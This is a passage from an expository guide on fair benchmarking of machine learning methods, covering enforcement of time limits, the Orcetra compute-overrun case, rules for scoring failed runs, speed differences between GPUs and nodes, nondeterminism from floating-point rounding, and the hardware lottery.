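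A harness can kill an overrunning method from a separate process, so the limit doesn't depend on the method stopping itself. The harness Pinchuk used for data-science agents enforces its time limit from outside, with a small grace period. It counts a late run as a timeout even if the agent has already written a prediction file.

Killing the main process does not always kill the processes it started. Thomas found this when running AutoGluon on several machines with Ray, a program that distributes work over a cluster. Ray sometimes killed a task when memory ran short but left the task's AutoGluon process running. It then counted the machine as free and sent it another task, which led to more memory failures. An extra Ray setting fixed the problem. In a comparison of several systems, a fault like this could make one system fail because of a process left over from another.

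Thomas also found that Ray uses its core and memory figures only to schedule tasks. On an eight-core machine, a task that requests two cores can use all eight unless something else stops it.

### What reliable measurement requires

Beyer and colleagues ran into the problem of child processes at SV-COMP 2013, a competition for programs that check other programs for errors. One entry ran several analyses as child processes. Linux adds a child's CPU time to its parent's total only if the parent waits for the child to end, and this program did not wait, so the measured times were far too low. The organisers noticed this only by chance and had to repeat the runs with a corrected version of the program.

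Their answer was BenchExec, a free tool for running benchmarks on Linux, and a set of five requirements:

1. Measure and limit the CPU time and peak memory of the whole run, including all child processes.
2. When a run reaches a limit, stop every process that belongs to it.
3. Never let two runs share a physical core.
4. Give each run memory attached to the same processor as its cores.
5. Prevent swapping, in which the computer moves data from memory to a much slower disk.

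BenchExec meets the first two with control groups, or cgroups, a Linux feature that treats a set of processes as one unit. A new process automatically joins its parent's group, and the harness can prevent it from leaving. The operating system adds up CPU time for the whole group. It also counts shared memory only once, whereas adding up each process's memory would count it repeatedly. To end a run, BenchExec can freeze the whole group, send every process a kill signal and unfreeze them, so that none has time to start another process before it is killed.

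The third and fourth requirements prevent slowdowns that have nothing to do with the method. Many processors present each physical core to the operating system as two virtual cores. When Beyer and colleagues forced two runs of the same program onto one physical core, the program's CPU time rose by 41%. A run that needs 50 seconds on its own core would then need about 70 and exceed a 60-second limit. On a machine with two processors, forcing each run to use the memory attached to the other processor increased CPU time by 11%.

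These arrangements were deliberately bad, so the usual effect should be smaller. In *Variance and Resource Usage of Computational Experiments*, Sivarasa (2026) used a shared university cluster to repeat runs of a planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Requesting local memory did not make the running times clearly more stable.

Jobs on the cluster Sivarasa used had no permission to create the control groups that BenchExec needs for full isolation, so Sivarasa relied on the scheduler's limits instead and recorded in the thesis what they left uncontrolled. Researchers who plan to use BenchExec on a shared cluster should check for this permission before designing the experiment.

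Control groups also have no built-in limit on total CPU time, so BenchExec checks the total at intervals, and a run can go slightly over. More importantly, its designers assumed that programs would stay on one machine and not use the network. That assumption holds for most of the methods in SRBench, but not for AI agents whose language models run on a provider's servers.

### How Orcetra won with a limit it did not keep

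An instructive case of a badly enforced limit comes from Zhang and Zhao, developers who investigated their own result. They had compared Orcetra with AutoGluon and FLAML on 513 public datasets, with a nominal budget of 60 seconds for each.

| System | Datasets won | Median time per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Orcetra | 57.1% | 120 seconds |
| AutoGluon | 21.6% | 62 seconds |
| FLAML | 10.9% | 70 seconds |

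The remaining 10.3% were ties. Orcetra's lead was far too large to be due to chance and appeared in both classification and regression. But Orcetra exceeded the limit on 78% of the datasets and used more than twice the limit on half of them.

Orcetra also had an unrelated advantage because it scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the best score. AutoGluon and FLAML each chose a model using only the training data, then scored it on the test data once. With dozens of candidates, some score better on a particular test set by luck, so Orcetra's reported score partly reflected luck.

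The harness made the overruns worse by running four datasets at a time on a 20-core machine, with each model set to use all 20 cores, so the runs slowed one another down. AutoGluon trained fewer models and still finished near 60 seconds. FLAML also cut its search short but then had to complete its final fit. Orcetra finished any training step it had started. If contention doubles the length of a 40-second step that begins at second 50, Orcetra ends at second 130 instead of second 90. The same 60-second setting therefore gave the three systems different amounts of compute, and the difference grew with the load on the machine.

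A later rerun shows how misleading this can be. Zhang and Zhao added a step that combines Orcetra's best models and tested it on the 131 regression datasets. Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, although it never selected the combined model and its score was identical on 117 of the datasets. AutoGluon scored worse on 88 datasets and FLAML on 59. Orcetra's median time rose from 97 to 146 seconds, which suggests that the machine was busier. Under the heavier load, AutoGluon and FLAML did less work, while Orcetra took longer.

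Rerunning all three systems together in this test did not prevent the error. Preventing it would have required a limit that applied equally to all three. Combining the rerun with the older classification results would also have raised Orcetra's overall share of wins to 61.2%. Zhang and Zhao mistakenly combined them in their first analysis because nothing in the results folder distinguished the two runs.

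They then repeated the comparison on a random sample of the datasets with three changes:

1. Orcetra set aside a fifth of the training data to choose its model. It then retrained that model on all the training data and took the test once.
2. The search ran in a separate process. It stopped proposing models after 60 seconds, and the harness would kill it if it had not finished by the end of a grace period.
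3. The harness still worked on four datasets at a time, but each run had five cores to itself, whichever system it was testing.

| Result on the same 143 datasets | Original run | Corrected run |
|---|---|---|
| Orcetra wins | 59.4% | 34.3% |
| AutoGluon wins | 19.6% | 27.3% |
| FLAML wins | 11.2% | 28.0% |
| Ties | 9.8% | 10.5% |

Orcetra still won on more datasets than it lost, 73 to 62 against FLAML and 68 to 62 against AutoGluon, but these leads were now small enough to be due to chance.

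Even the corrected limit was loose. Orcetra's search exceeded the 60-second budget on every dataset, with a median time of 68 seconds and a maximum of 185. The harness never killed it, so the grace period was apparently at least two minutes, twice the budget. A shorter grace period would have made the comparison stricter, but some runs would have ended with no model.

### How much each fault contributed

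Zhang and Zhao tried to separate the two faults by recording two scores from the same search on each of 104 datasets. One was the best test score among Orcetra's candidates, which the old rule would have reported. The other was the test score of the candidate that did best on the validation data. Orcetra won 37.5% of the datasets under the old rule and 32.7% under the new one, so choosing on test data raised its win rate by 4.8 percentage points. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining fall, about 20 points, to unequal compute.

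The first figure comes from a good design, since only the selection rule differs, but 4.8 points is just 5 of 104 datasets. If these are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 11 points. The effect may also have been larger in the original run, because the advantage grows with the number of candidates, averaging 0.11 points of accuracy among the first 2 and 0.27 among the first 80. The corrected search tried a median of 16 candidates, compared with perhaps 40 originally (nobody logged the number). The two faults therefore reinforced each other, because every extra minute gave Orcetra more test scores to choose from.

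The figure for compute is less reliable. Zhang and Zhao found it by subtraction, so it includes everything else that changed between the two runs. The subtraction also combines results from two sets of datasets. With the corrected rules, Orcetra won 40.4% of the 104 datasets but only 34.3% of the 143, which suggests the smaller set was unusually favourable to it. The paper describes the corrected run as still in progress, so the numbers may change.

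This explanation is hard to reconcile with an earlier experiment, in which Orcetra and FLAML ran on one dataset at a time with a 30-second limit. Their median times were almost equal, at 30.0 and 31.3 seconds, but Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets. The difference in median times cannot explain that lead, and an advantage of about 5 points from the test data would be too small to explain it. Some of Orcetra's runs went far over the limit, and it may also be better than FLAML at 30 seconds. Repeating the experiment with the corrected rules would help decide between these two possibilities.

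The original lead clearly came largely from the protocol, and unequal compute was probably the larger fault at 60 seconds. To measure properly how much each fault contributed, Zhang and Zhao would need to run four versions of the experiment on the same datasets, with both faults, each fault alone, and neither.

### What to record when a run fails

Strict enforcement leaves more runs without a result, and the harness has to record something for them. Leaving them out can make a method that fails on hard datasets look better than it is, as with the 15-minute limit in the earlier AutoML comparison. In *AMLB*, failures were more common on large datasets and on those where one class is much rarer than the others. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025), which compares methods for filling in missing data, found that most crashes and timeouts occurred on the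 largest datasets.

*Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data* (2026) ran each method 7,392 times. MICE failed 7,144 times, while all the other methods together failed 384 times. Averaging over successful runs would score MICE only on the 3% of cases it could handle.

The choice of rule can change the winner, as in this invented example. Two methods each have 60 minutes per dataset, and method B reaches the limit on the fourth dataset.

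| Dataset | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% in 30 minutes | 92% in 10 minutes |
| 2 | 84% in 30 minutes | 88% in 12 minutes |
| 3 | 80% in 40 minutes | 84% in 20 minutes |
| 4 | 68% in 50 minutes | No result after 60 minutes |

Suppose that B had already saved a rougher model with 62% accuracy on dataset 4, that it would have reached 74% after 75 minutes, and that always guessing the most common class gives 50%.

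| Rule for the failed run | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude it from B's average | 80.0% | 88.0% | B |
| Exclude dataset 4 for both | 84.0% | 88.0% | B |
| Worst possible score (0%) | 80.0% | 66.0% | A |
| Baseline score (50%) | 80.0% | 78.5% | A |
| Last valid result (62%) | 80.0% | 81.5% | B |
| Accept the late result (74%) | 80.0% | 84.5% | B |
| Average time, counting the failure as 60 minutes | 37.5 min | 25.5 min | B |
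| Average time, counting the failure as 600 minutes | 37.5 min | 160.5 min | A |

B wins on accuracy if the scoring rule gives it more than 56% on dataset 4. A wins on time if the rule counts the failure as more than 108 minutes. The data do not determine what accuracy or time to assign to the failure, so by picking a rule the organiser is in effect choosing how much a failure matters.

### Choosing a rule

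When one method fails on a dataset, excluding that dataset for both methods makes one method's score depend on where the other fails, even though it treats them alike. *Rethinking the handling of method failure in comparison studies* (Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one method fails on 20% of datasets and averages 0.85 on the rest. The other never fails and averages 0.72 overall, but it also averages 0.85 on the datasets where the first succeeds. Excluding the failures for both gives a tie, although only the second method can handle every dataset.

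Giving a run that breaks the limit the worst possible score makes sense when a missing answer is as useless as a wrong one. The metric must have a worst value, as accuracy does, but running time has no upper bound. AlgoPerf can assign an infinite time to a missed target only because its scoring formula turns that time into zero credit. Comparisons of solvers often use a penalised average time instead, in which a timeout counts as a multiple of the limit, typically two or ten. The multiple is arbitrary, and the resulting average no longer measures how long a user would wait.

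*AMLB* gives a failed run the score of a constant predictor, which returns the same answer for every input. Its organisers considered using the score of a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, as a more realistic substitute. They decided against it because a random forest takes a long time to train on large datasets, so a system that failed would get a good model's score without spending that time. They accept that their rule is harsh and hope it encourages developers to make their systems more reliable.

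Wünsch and colleagues object to filling in scores at all. They argue that a method that crashes has no accuracy on that dataset, so there is no unobserved value to fill in. They recommend testing the whole procedure a user would follow, including what they would do after a failure, for example "use B, and if it fails, use A". In the example above, this gives B's users 68% on dataset 4 and an average of 83%, which beats A alone. But running B for an hour and then A for 50 minutes takes 110 minutes, which breaks the limit on that dataset.

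The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a constant predictor is also a fallback that a user could choose. It takes almost no time, so *AMLB*'s rule in effect tests each system with the fastest possible fallback. The rule's weakness is that few people whose AutoML system crashed would settle for a constant answer. But it is still the better default for a benchmark with a strict time limit, because any stronger fallback needs time that the failed run has already used.

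Scoring the last valid result is fairer to methods that improve steadily and save their progress, and it suits AI agents that write their answer to a file. The organiser has to announce this rule in advance so that entrants can design their methods to save early. The method must also select which result to submit, because a harness that picks the best of several saved models by test score repeats Orcetra's mistake. Pinchuk's stricter rule suits users who need the whole process to end on time, but under it an agent can lose a finished answer by spending a few more seconds trying to improve it.

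If a run fails because the machine crashed, the harness should repeat it, because the crash is not evidence about the method. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* reports 35 failed runs that succeeded on a second attempt. The same retry rule has to apply to every method, or the methods the benchmark's organisers care about most will get more chances.

When a time limit exists only to save the organiser money, a method that times out would still have produced a result if given longer. Someone with a single dataset might happily wait three hours for a method that a benchmark stops after one. Wünsch and colleagues suggest running the slow method without the tight limit on a random subset of the datasets, preferably one the organiser picks before seeing any results. If the limit represents a real deadline, as in SV-COMP, which counts only results produced within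 15 minutes of CPU time and 15 GB of memory, a late answer should receive no credit.

Organisers can also report failures and scores separately. Sivarasa counts failures and compares running times only on tasks that both configurations solved often enough. This keeps invented times out of the averages, but readers need both figures, because the running times alone are biased in the same way as any other results that exclude failures. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) warns against a subtler way of hiding failures: switching to a measure they do not affect, such as a trimmed mean. This can obscure a method's problems and encourages organisers to pick whichever measure gives the result they want.

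The effect of the rule for scoring failed runs depends on how many runs fail. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. They combined four rules for failed runs with different choices of datasets, accuracy measure and averaging method, which gave 288 rankings. Twelve of the 13 methods came first or second in at least one ranking. The rule for failed runs generally had less influence than the other choices, and in some settings it did not change the ranking.

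That is reassuring for comparisons with few failures, but it would not hold for one like the MICE example. An organiser can check whether the ranking depends on the rule by applying a second rule to the same results, which needs no new runs. The organiser should still set the main rule before the first run, because someone who has seen results like those in the table above could choose the rule that makes B win.

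## Running a comparison on machines of unequal speed

A strictly enforced time limit stops every run after the same number of minutes, but a run on a slow node gets less done in that time. On a node 1.5 times slower than the others, a 60-minute run does as much work as the others do in 40 minutes.

This can change a ranking. The score curves of the invented methods A and B from the discussion of time limits cross at 40 minutes, so with a 60-minute limit the winner depends on the nodes:

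| Nodes | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on normal nodes | 67.2% | 70.7% | B |
| Both on slow nodes | 66.0% | 66.0% | Tie |
| Only A on a slow node | 66.0% | 70.7% | B |
| Only B on a slow node | 67.2% | 66.0% | A |

### Why nodes differ in speed

Many clusters contain several models of machine because their owners buy new nodes every few years and keep the old ones. The *Random Symbolic Boosting* comparison used a similar mix of processors. The scheduler usually lists each node's processor, so these differences are easy to find.

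Nominally identical chips also differ in speed, because imprecise manufacturing makes some need more power than others to run at the same clock frequency. A modern processor lowers its frequency when it reaches its power or temperature limit, so a chip that needs more power settles at a lower speed. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, recorded this on two GPUs multiplying large matrices. Both reached their 300-watt limit, but one then ran at about 1,440 MHz and the other at about 1,327 MHz. The slower GPU took 8% longer, although both averaged 44°C.

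Cooling can add to the differences. In one air-cooled cluster, GPU temperatures varied by more than 30°C, and the hottest GPUs tended to be slow. In a cluster cooled with mineral oil, two GPUs in the same cabinet were so slow that the operators decided to inspect the pump that stirs the oil. Water cooling made temperatures much more even but did not reduce the variation in speed.

The third cause is load from other users, which changes from hour to hour. Runs on the same node compete for memory and power, as the runs in Orcetra's harness did, and runs on different nodes share the network and disks. Testing a node in the morning therefore reveals its permanent defects but not its load that afternoon.

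### How much identical GPUs vary

The study by Sinha and colleagues is still the usual baseline. It covers five large clusters in the United States, with over 18,800 hours of measurements on more than 90% of their GPUs. Although each cluster had only one model of GPU, performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%, depending on the program. These figures are the gap between the fastest and slowest GPUs, excluding outliers, divided by the median. The outliers were up to 1.5 times slower than the median GPU when multiplying matrices, and up to 3.5 times slower when training the image network ResNet-50.

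One of the clusters, Longhorn in Texas, ran several programs on the same GPUs:

| Program | Variation between GPUs |
|---|---|
| Training ResNet-50 on four GPUs | 22% |
| Training ResNet-50 on one GPU | 14% |
| Matrix multiplication | 9% |
| Training the language model BERT on four GPUs | 8% |
| PageRank, which ranks the nodes of a network | 1% |
| LAMMPS, a simulation of molecules | Under 1% |

PageRank and LAMMPS spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so the GPUs draw less power and can stay at their maximum frequency. Matrix multiplication keeps the arithmetic units fully busy and pushes the GPUs to their power limit.

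Power limits explain the ResNet-50 result less well. Most GPUs ran at their maximum frequency during that training, and frequency was almost uncorrelated with running time. Something else must have slowed some of them, perhaps image loading or faults in particular nodes.

Slow GPUs tend to stay slow. Eight of the ten slowest GPUs for matrix multiplication on Longhorn were also outliers for ResNet-50, and the overall variation was similar on every day of the week. When the researchers repeated the matrix test on the same GPU, the run time typically varied by less than 0.5% on two clusters, but by about 6% on a third, which had AMD GPUs. Repeating every run of a benchmark on one slow GPU will therefore give a consistent but misleading result.

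Newer hardware has the same problem. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) measured the speed of matrix multiplication on more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in production clusters used to train large models. Speed varied by 1.6% to 14% between GPUs, depending on the cluster and the type of GPU. It also varied by 1% to 6.5% over 1,000 repetitions on a single typical GPU. Temperature limits accounted for 76% of the recorded frequency changes, whereas in the older study temperature was only weakly related to speed. The main cause therefore seems to differ between data centres, so an organiser can't assume that GPUs in a well-cooled cluster run at the same speed, or that speeds in a hot cluster vary only because of power limits.

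Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM*, found a larger gap when they ran a language model on 128 Nvidia L40 GPUs. The fastest GPU produced 27.7% more tokens per second than the slowest. Within a single node of eight GPUs, the gap was up to 7.7% over a week. The 27.7% includes outliers, which the 8% from 2022 leaves out, so the two figures don't show that GPU speeds have become more uneven.

In one node that Wawdhane and colleagues tested, one GPU was the slowest and another the fastest at every batch size, but the gap between them grew with the batch size. They explain that larger batches use more power and push each GPU closer to its limits. A method that works a GPU harder can therefore lose more time on a slower one.

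They also report a spread of 1.4% on Amazon's Trainium chips, compared with 15.9% on the L40s. However, the Trainium test used a different language model and a batch a quarter of the size, so the chip may not account for the whole difference.

*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier work in which program performance varied by up to 20% between CPUs of the same model. This matters for benchmarks like SRBench, where most methods run on a single CPU core.

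### The odds of getting a slow GPU

If a share p of the GPUs in a cluster is slow and the scheduler picks n of them independently, the chance that a job gets at least one slow GPU is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In most large training jobs, the GPUs exchange results after every step and wait for the last one to finish, so a single slow GPU delays all the others. If 5% of GPUs are slow, the chance that a job gets at least one of them is 5% on one GPU, 19% on four, 34% on eight and 96% on 64.

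The same cluster therefore slows methods more when they use more GPUs. Suppose the slow GPUs are 1.5 times slower and every run has a 60-minute limit. On average, a one-GPU method gets the equivalent of 59 minutes on normal GPUs and an eight-GPU method gets about 53, even though the scheduler treats both the same way.

The formula overestimates the risk if slow GPUs tend to be in the same nodes. On Longhorn, 18% of GPUs were 6–7% slower than the fastest in the matrix test. The formula gives a 55% chance that a four-GPU job gets at least one of these slower GPUs, but Sinha and colleagues put it at 40–50%. The formula treats the four GPUs as independent draws, but GPUs from one node share the same cooling and cabinet.

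### Slowdown from other users' jobs

Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues studied what happens when several training jobs share a supercomputer's network (*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, 2026). They ran more than 450 experiments on four European supercomputers and two smaller systems, using about 5,300 node-hours. Some runs used a reserved part of the machine, and others went through the ordinary queue.

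They compared several ways of dividing training among GPUs. In plain data parallelism, every GPU keeps a full copy of the model, and the GPUs combine their updates after each step. On the supercomputers, combining updates often took more than 70% of the running time in larger jobs. Fully sharded data parallelism splits the model among the GPUs and does most of its communication during calculation, so the GPUs spent less than 10% of the time waiting for the network.

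Contention usually slowed sharded training by less than 10%, although a few runs on one machine became up to 60% slower. Its effect on plain data parallelism varied widely, and one eight-GPU run on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo slowed down by a factor of 106.

That extreme figure is a poor guide to a run that lasts an hour. The data-parallel steps were very short, and each run had only 6 to 10 of them, so one brief delay could dominate the result. On another machine, Alps, data parallelism was so unstable that Raffi and colleagues could not measure a proper baseline.

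More worrying for benchmark organisers, runs of a mixture-of-experts model on about 1,000 of Leonardo's GPUs took on average up to 65% longer than the baseline when they went through the ordinary queue. A 65% slowdown would reduce a 60-minute budget to about 36 minutes of work. The scheduler had scattered these jobs over more than ten sections of the network. Jobs that stayed within three sections had no such slowdown.

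The size of these effects in real training is uncertain, because the experiments sent real messages but replaced the calculations with timed pauses. In one check on a single node, real training software took about 2.5 times as long as the simulation. If real calculations take longer than the pauses, communication makes up a smaller share of the running time, and contention should slow the job less. The finding that contention hurts some approaches much more than others is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

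### When slow nodes bias a ranking

Slow nodes add only noise if every run is assigned to a random node and all the methods are equally sensitive to a slow one. Suppose 10% of nodes are 1.5 times slower. Method B in the opening example loses 4.7 points on such a node, so its average falls by about 0.5 points. If each of 30 runs is assigned a node independently, the random assignment adds a standard error of only about 0.3 points.

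If all 30 runs instead go to the same node in one batch, there is a 10% chance that the average falls by the full 4.7 points, and the 30 scores will agree closely. Repeating a run with different random seeds does not protect against this, because the seeds change only the method's choices and every run still uses the same node.

A ranking becomes biased when the choice of node depends on the method. This can happen without anyone intending it:

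- A method that needs a lot of memory goes to a separate queue, whose nodes have older processors.
- One method's runs all start on a quiet weekend and another's on a busy Tuesday.
- A team adds a new method a year later and compares it with the old results, but the cluster has since received faster nodes.

More runs won't help in any of these cases. They make the averages more precise without removing the advantage.

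A well-designed scheduler can also cause bias. *PAL* (Jain, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes one that accounts for which GPUs are slow and assigns GPUs first to the jobs most sensitive to slow ones. In a test on 64 real GPUs, it cut average job completion time by 24% compared with an existing scheduler. This helps the cluster's users, but in a benchmark the scheduler would give the fastest GPUs to methods that do a lot of arithmetic and the slower ones to the rest.

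Random assignment doesn't remove every difference either, as the example of one-GPU and eight-GPU methods shows. Whether to correct for such a difference depends on where the reader will run the method. The uncorrected result is realistic for someone using the same shared cluster, who will face the same delays, but someone with a private machine needs a comparison without them. Von Laszewski and colleagues make a similar point about supercomputer benchmarks, which often run with exclusive access to the hardware. These benchmarks measure the best achievable performance but leave out the queues and competing jobs that most users face.

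### How to reduce the effect

An organiser should first remove what differences between nodes they can, then spread the rest evenly across the methods, and finally check whether any still matter.

The first step is to request one node type for the whole benchmark. This removes what is usually the largest difference between machines, but jobs wait longer in the queue. Some methods will still suit the chosen processor better than others, but everyone can see which processor was used.

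Next, the organiser should reserve whole nodes, so that nobody else's jobs run on them. This wastes most of the node for one-core methods unless the benchmark runs several methods side by side, each on its own physical core. Those runs still share memory and power, so every node should carry the same number of them at all times. Network traffic from other jobs can still slow a job that spans several nodes, but placing its nodes close together can help. On the German supercomputer JUPITER, Raffi and colleagues reduced the average slowdown of a 224-GPU job from about 15% to 5% by keeping its nodes in groups of four on the same network switch.

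All methods should run on the same node for a given dataset and repetition. A slow node then slows all of them, so it affects the difference between their scores less. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's repeated-run studies relied on this. The methods should run in random order, because the node may warm up or the network may get busier during the day.

Running every method in sequence on one node can take longer than many clusters allow for a single job. In SRBench, one repetition of the 21 CPU methods on one dataset could take up to 123 hours this way. The organiser can split the work into several jobs and request the same node by name each time, or run the methods in parallel on separate cores.

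Where this is impossible, the organiser should assign runs to nodes at random. Leaving the choice to the scheduler does not achieve this, because the scheduler fills whichever nodes are free, and those depend on when the jobs arrive and what resources they require. It is safer to shuffle the complete list of runs before submitting it, so that no method's runs all arrive together.

Whatever the design, the harness should record at least the name of the node each run used. For GPU runs, the serial number of each GPU is better, because GPUs within a node differ too. Clock frequency and temperature during the run help explain a slow result. Recording this information adds almost no overhead, and without it nobody can check for node effects later.

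The last step is to repeat runs on different nodes and test whether the node made a difference. One simple test works as follows:

1. For every combination of method and dataset, subtract the average score from each run's score. What remains is how much better or worse than usual that run did.
2. Average these remainders for each node, and measure how far apart the nodes' averages are.
3. Shuffle the node names among the runs of each method on each dataset, and repeat the second step. Do this 1,000 times.
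4. If the real spread is larger than in at least 950 of the shuffled versions, the node probably affected the scores.

The test needs several nodes for each combination, and it will miss small effects if there are few runs. For methods that finish before the limit, it can use running times instead of scores, which makes a slow node easier to detect.

An organiser can also find slow nodes before the benchmark starts by running a short test program on each one. Von Laszewski and colleagues suggest excluding the slow nodes or grouping nodes of similar speed. They note that testing thousands of GPUs is laborious but needs doing only once, since slow GPUs generally stay slow. The organiser should fix the threshold for exclusion in advance, so that nobody can drop a node because a favoured method did badly there.

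### Why one speed factor per node is not enough

Correcting the times afterwards is not a reliable substitute for these steps, because a node often doesn't slow every method equally, as the measurements from Longhorn show. If a test program takes 1.5 times as long on one node, dividing every running time on that node by 1.5 is right only for methods that the node slows by the same factor.

Suppose three methods each take 60 minutes on the slow node, and the test program was a matrix multiplication:

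| Method | Its actual slowdown | Time on a normal node | Time after dividing by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly arithmetic | 1.5 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Mixed | 1.2 | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Mostly waiting for memory | 1.01 | 59 minutes | 40 minutes |

The correction works only for the first method. It makes the memory-bound method look about a third faster than it is, and turns a clear difference into a three-way tie.

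Jain and colleagues faced this problem in scheduling and gave each GPU a separate score for each class of program. They classified programs by how heavily they use memory and arithmetic units, then measured a representative of each class on every GPU. A score of 1.5 means programs in that class take 50% longer than on the median GPU. A benchmark could do the same, but it would have to classify every method, and a method may behave differently on small and large datasets.

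Even correct factors can only adjust the running times of methods that finish. If the time limit stops a method early, the factors can't be used to work out the score it would have reached. The organiser could instead give each method a longer limit on slow nodes, but would have to know the factors before the runs begin. Running all the methods on the same kind of node is usually less work.

### When hardware changes the answers

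The type of processor can also change what a model outputs, because different processors may add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the sum depend on the order. Many language models use a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0043, which BF16 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

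GPUs split long sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that the software splits these sums differently on each type of GPU, and that the specialised arithmetic units also round differently. *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that a training run can therefore be exactly repeatable on one GPU and still give different results on another model of GPU.

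These differences are tiny, but a language model can amplify them. It writes one token at a time, and in the usual "deterministic" setting it always picks the most probable one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two leading candidates were "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "know" was ahead. The two answers then continue from different words and can reach different conclusions.

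Yuan and colleagues tested four models in this setting on 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. With 32-bit numbers (FP32), the deviation was zero. The two models that don't write out long chains of reasoning varied by less than 2 points even in BF16.

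The number of GPUs and the batch size changed along with the GPU type, so the 9-point difference isn't the effect of GPU type alone. The test was also very small, and the difference amounts to fewer than three problems. On the 500-problem MATH500, more than 90% of the same model's answers differed in wording between configurations, but its accuracy varied by only about 1 point. Evidently, most of the wording changes didn't change the final answer, or their effects on accuracy cancelled out.

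Answer length varied more. On AIME, the length of the reasoning model's answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens across configurations. Under a token budget, the same model could therefore finish a problem on one configuration and run out of tokens on another.

Rounding affects other kinds of model too. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) ran AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, on five types of hardware. The main prediction was the same on all five for only 24 of 60 targets when the central part of the model used BF16, but for 59 when that part used 32-bit numbers.

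In comparisons of methods, these rounding differences are mostly noise, because there is no obvious reason for a changed token to help more often than it hurts. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise. When Yuan and colleagues let the reasoning model choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the variation between configurations on AIME fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem to 0.4 points with 64. They recommend either averaging over such runs or, for a single deterministic run, using 32-bit numbers, which need about twice the memory and time.

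Other methods make outputs agree more efficiently. Yuan and colleagues store the model in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which saves a third of the memory and leaves fewer than 3.4% of answers different. Cooper and colleagues fix the order of every sum in the model's linear layers, which account for most of the computation. Those layers gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU, and the whole model ran 1.2 to 3.1 times faster than with the earlier method.

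They also found a false alarm that other evaluators could easily repeat. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different inputs. This alone made answers differ between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts. An organiser should check that the inputs were identical before attributing differences to the hardware.

A fault in the software for one type of hardware is more serious than rounding, because it can push results consistently in one direction. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the outputs of tens of thousands of small models on hardware from several vendors. One operation used in training image models appeared to give wrong results on one platform, while all the other platforms agreed with each other. Comparing outputs from a few fixed inputs on every type of hardware before the benchmark starts would probably reveal such an error,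 but repeating runs on the faulty platform would not.

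## How hardware and software fit decides which method wins

Even when every run gets an equally fast node, one method's calculations may run at nearly the node's full speed and another's at a few per cent of it. Hooker argued in her 2020 essay on the hardware lottery that such differences have often decided which ideas in computing succeed.

### Hooker's argument

"The Hardware Lottery" uses neural networks as its main example. Researchers invented backpropagation, the algorithm that trains them, in 1963, reinvented it in 1976 and again in 1988, and combined it with an image-recognition design in 1989. Most of the necessary ideas therefore existed decades before the field widely accepted deep networks as promising.

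Hooker attributes the delay largely to CPUs. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which is much faster in parallel than one step at a time. On CPUs these multiplications quickly used up the memory bandwidth, so networks with many layers were impractical. Some researchers called for massively parallel machines in the early 1980s, and others worked on special chips later that decade, but these efforts had no shared software and too few customers to pay for development. In the 2000s, researchers found that GPUs were well suited to training networks.

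Software can also favor one method over another. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, languages designed for handling logical expressions. These suited symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules, but made neural networks cumbersome to program.

The essay also warns that future chips may not suit new methods. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have paying customers, and methods that need other operations run badly. For example, capsule networks, an image-recognition design that groups features in an unusual way, run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

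The historical evidence shows convincingly that hardware can delay a good idea, but not how often, because the cases are ideas that eventually succeeded. An idea that failed for lack of suitable hardware and never recovered looks just like a bad idea. Hooker acknowledges that there is little data on how an idea would have fared on different machines. Hardware was also not the only obstacle to neural networks, since ImageNet, the large collection of labelled images on which they had their breakthrough, appeared only in 2009.

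In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind point out that researchers now recast all kinds of problems as matrix multiplications to make use of current chips. They worry that an idea that can't be recast this way may never get a fair test. They also set out the opposing view. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued that the methods that make the best use of growing compute win in the end, and if he is right, deep learning won fairly. Ideas may even compete on more equal terms if everyone uses similar chips.

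This disagreement is hard to settle from history, because both sides expect methods that suit today's chips to dominate. But researchers can measure how much faster a chip runs the methods that suit it.

### What limits the speed of a calculation

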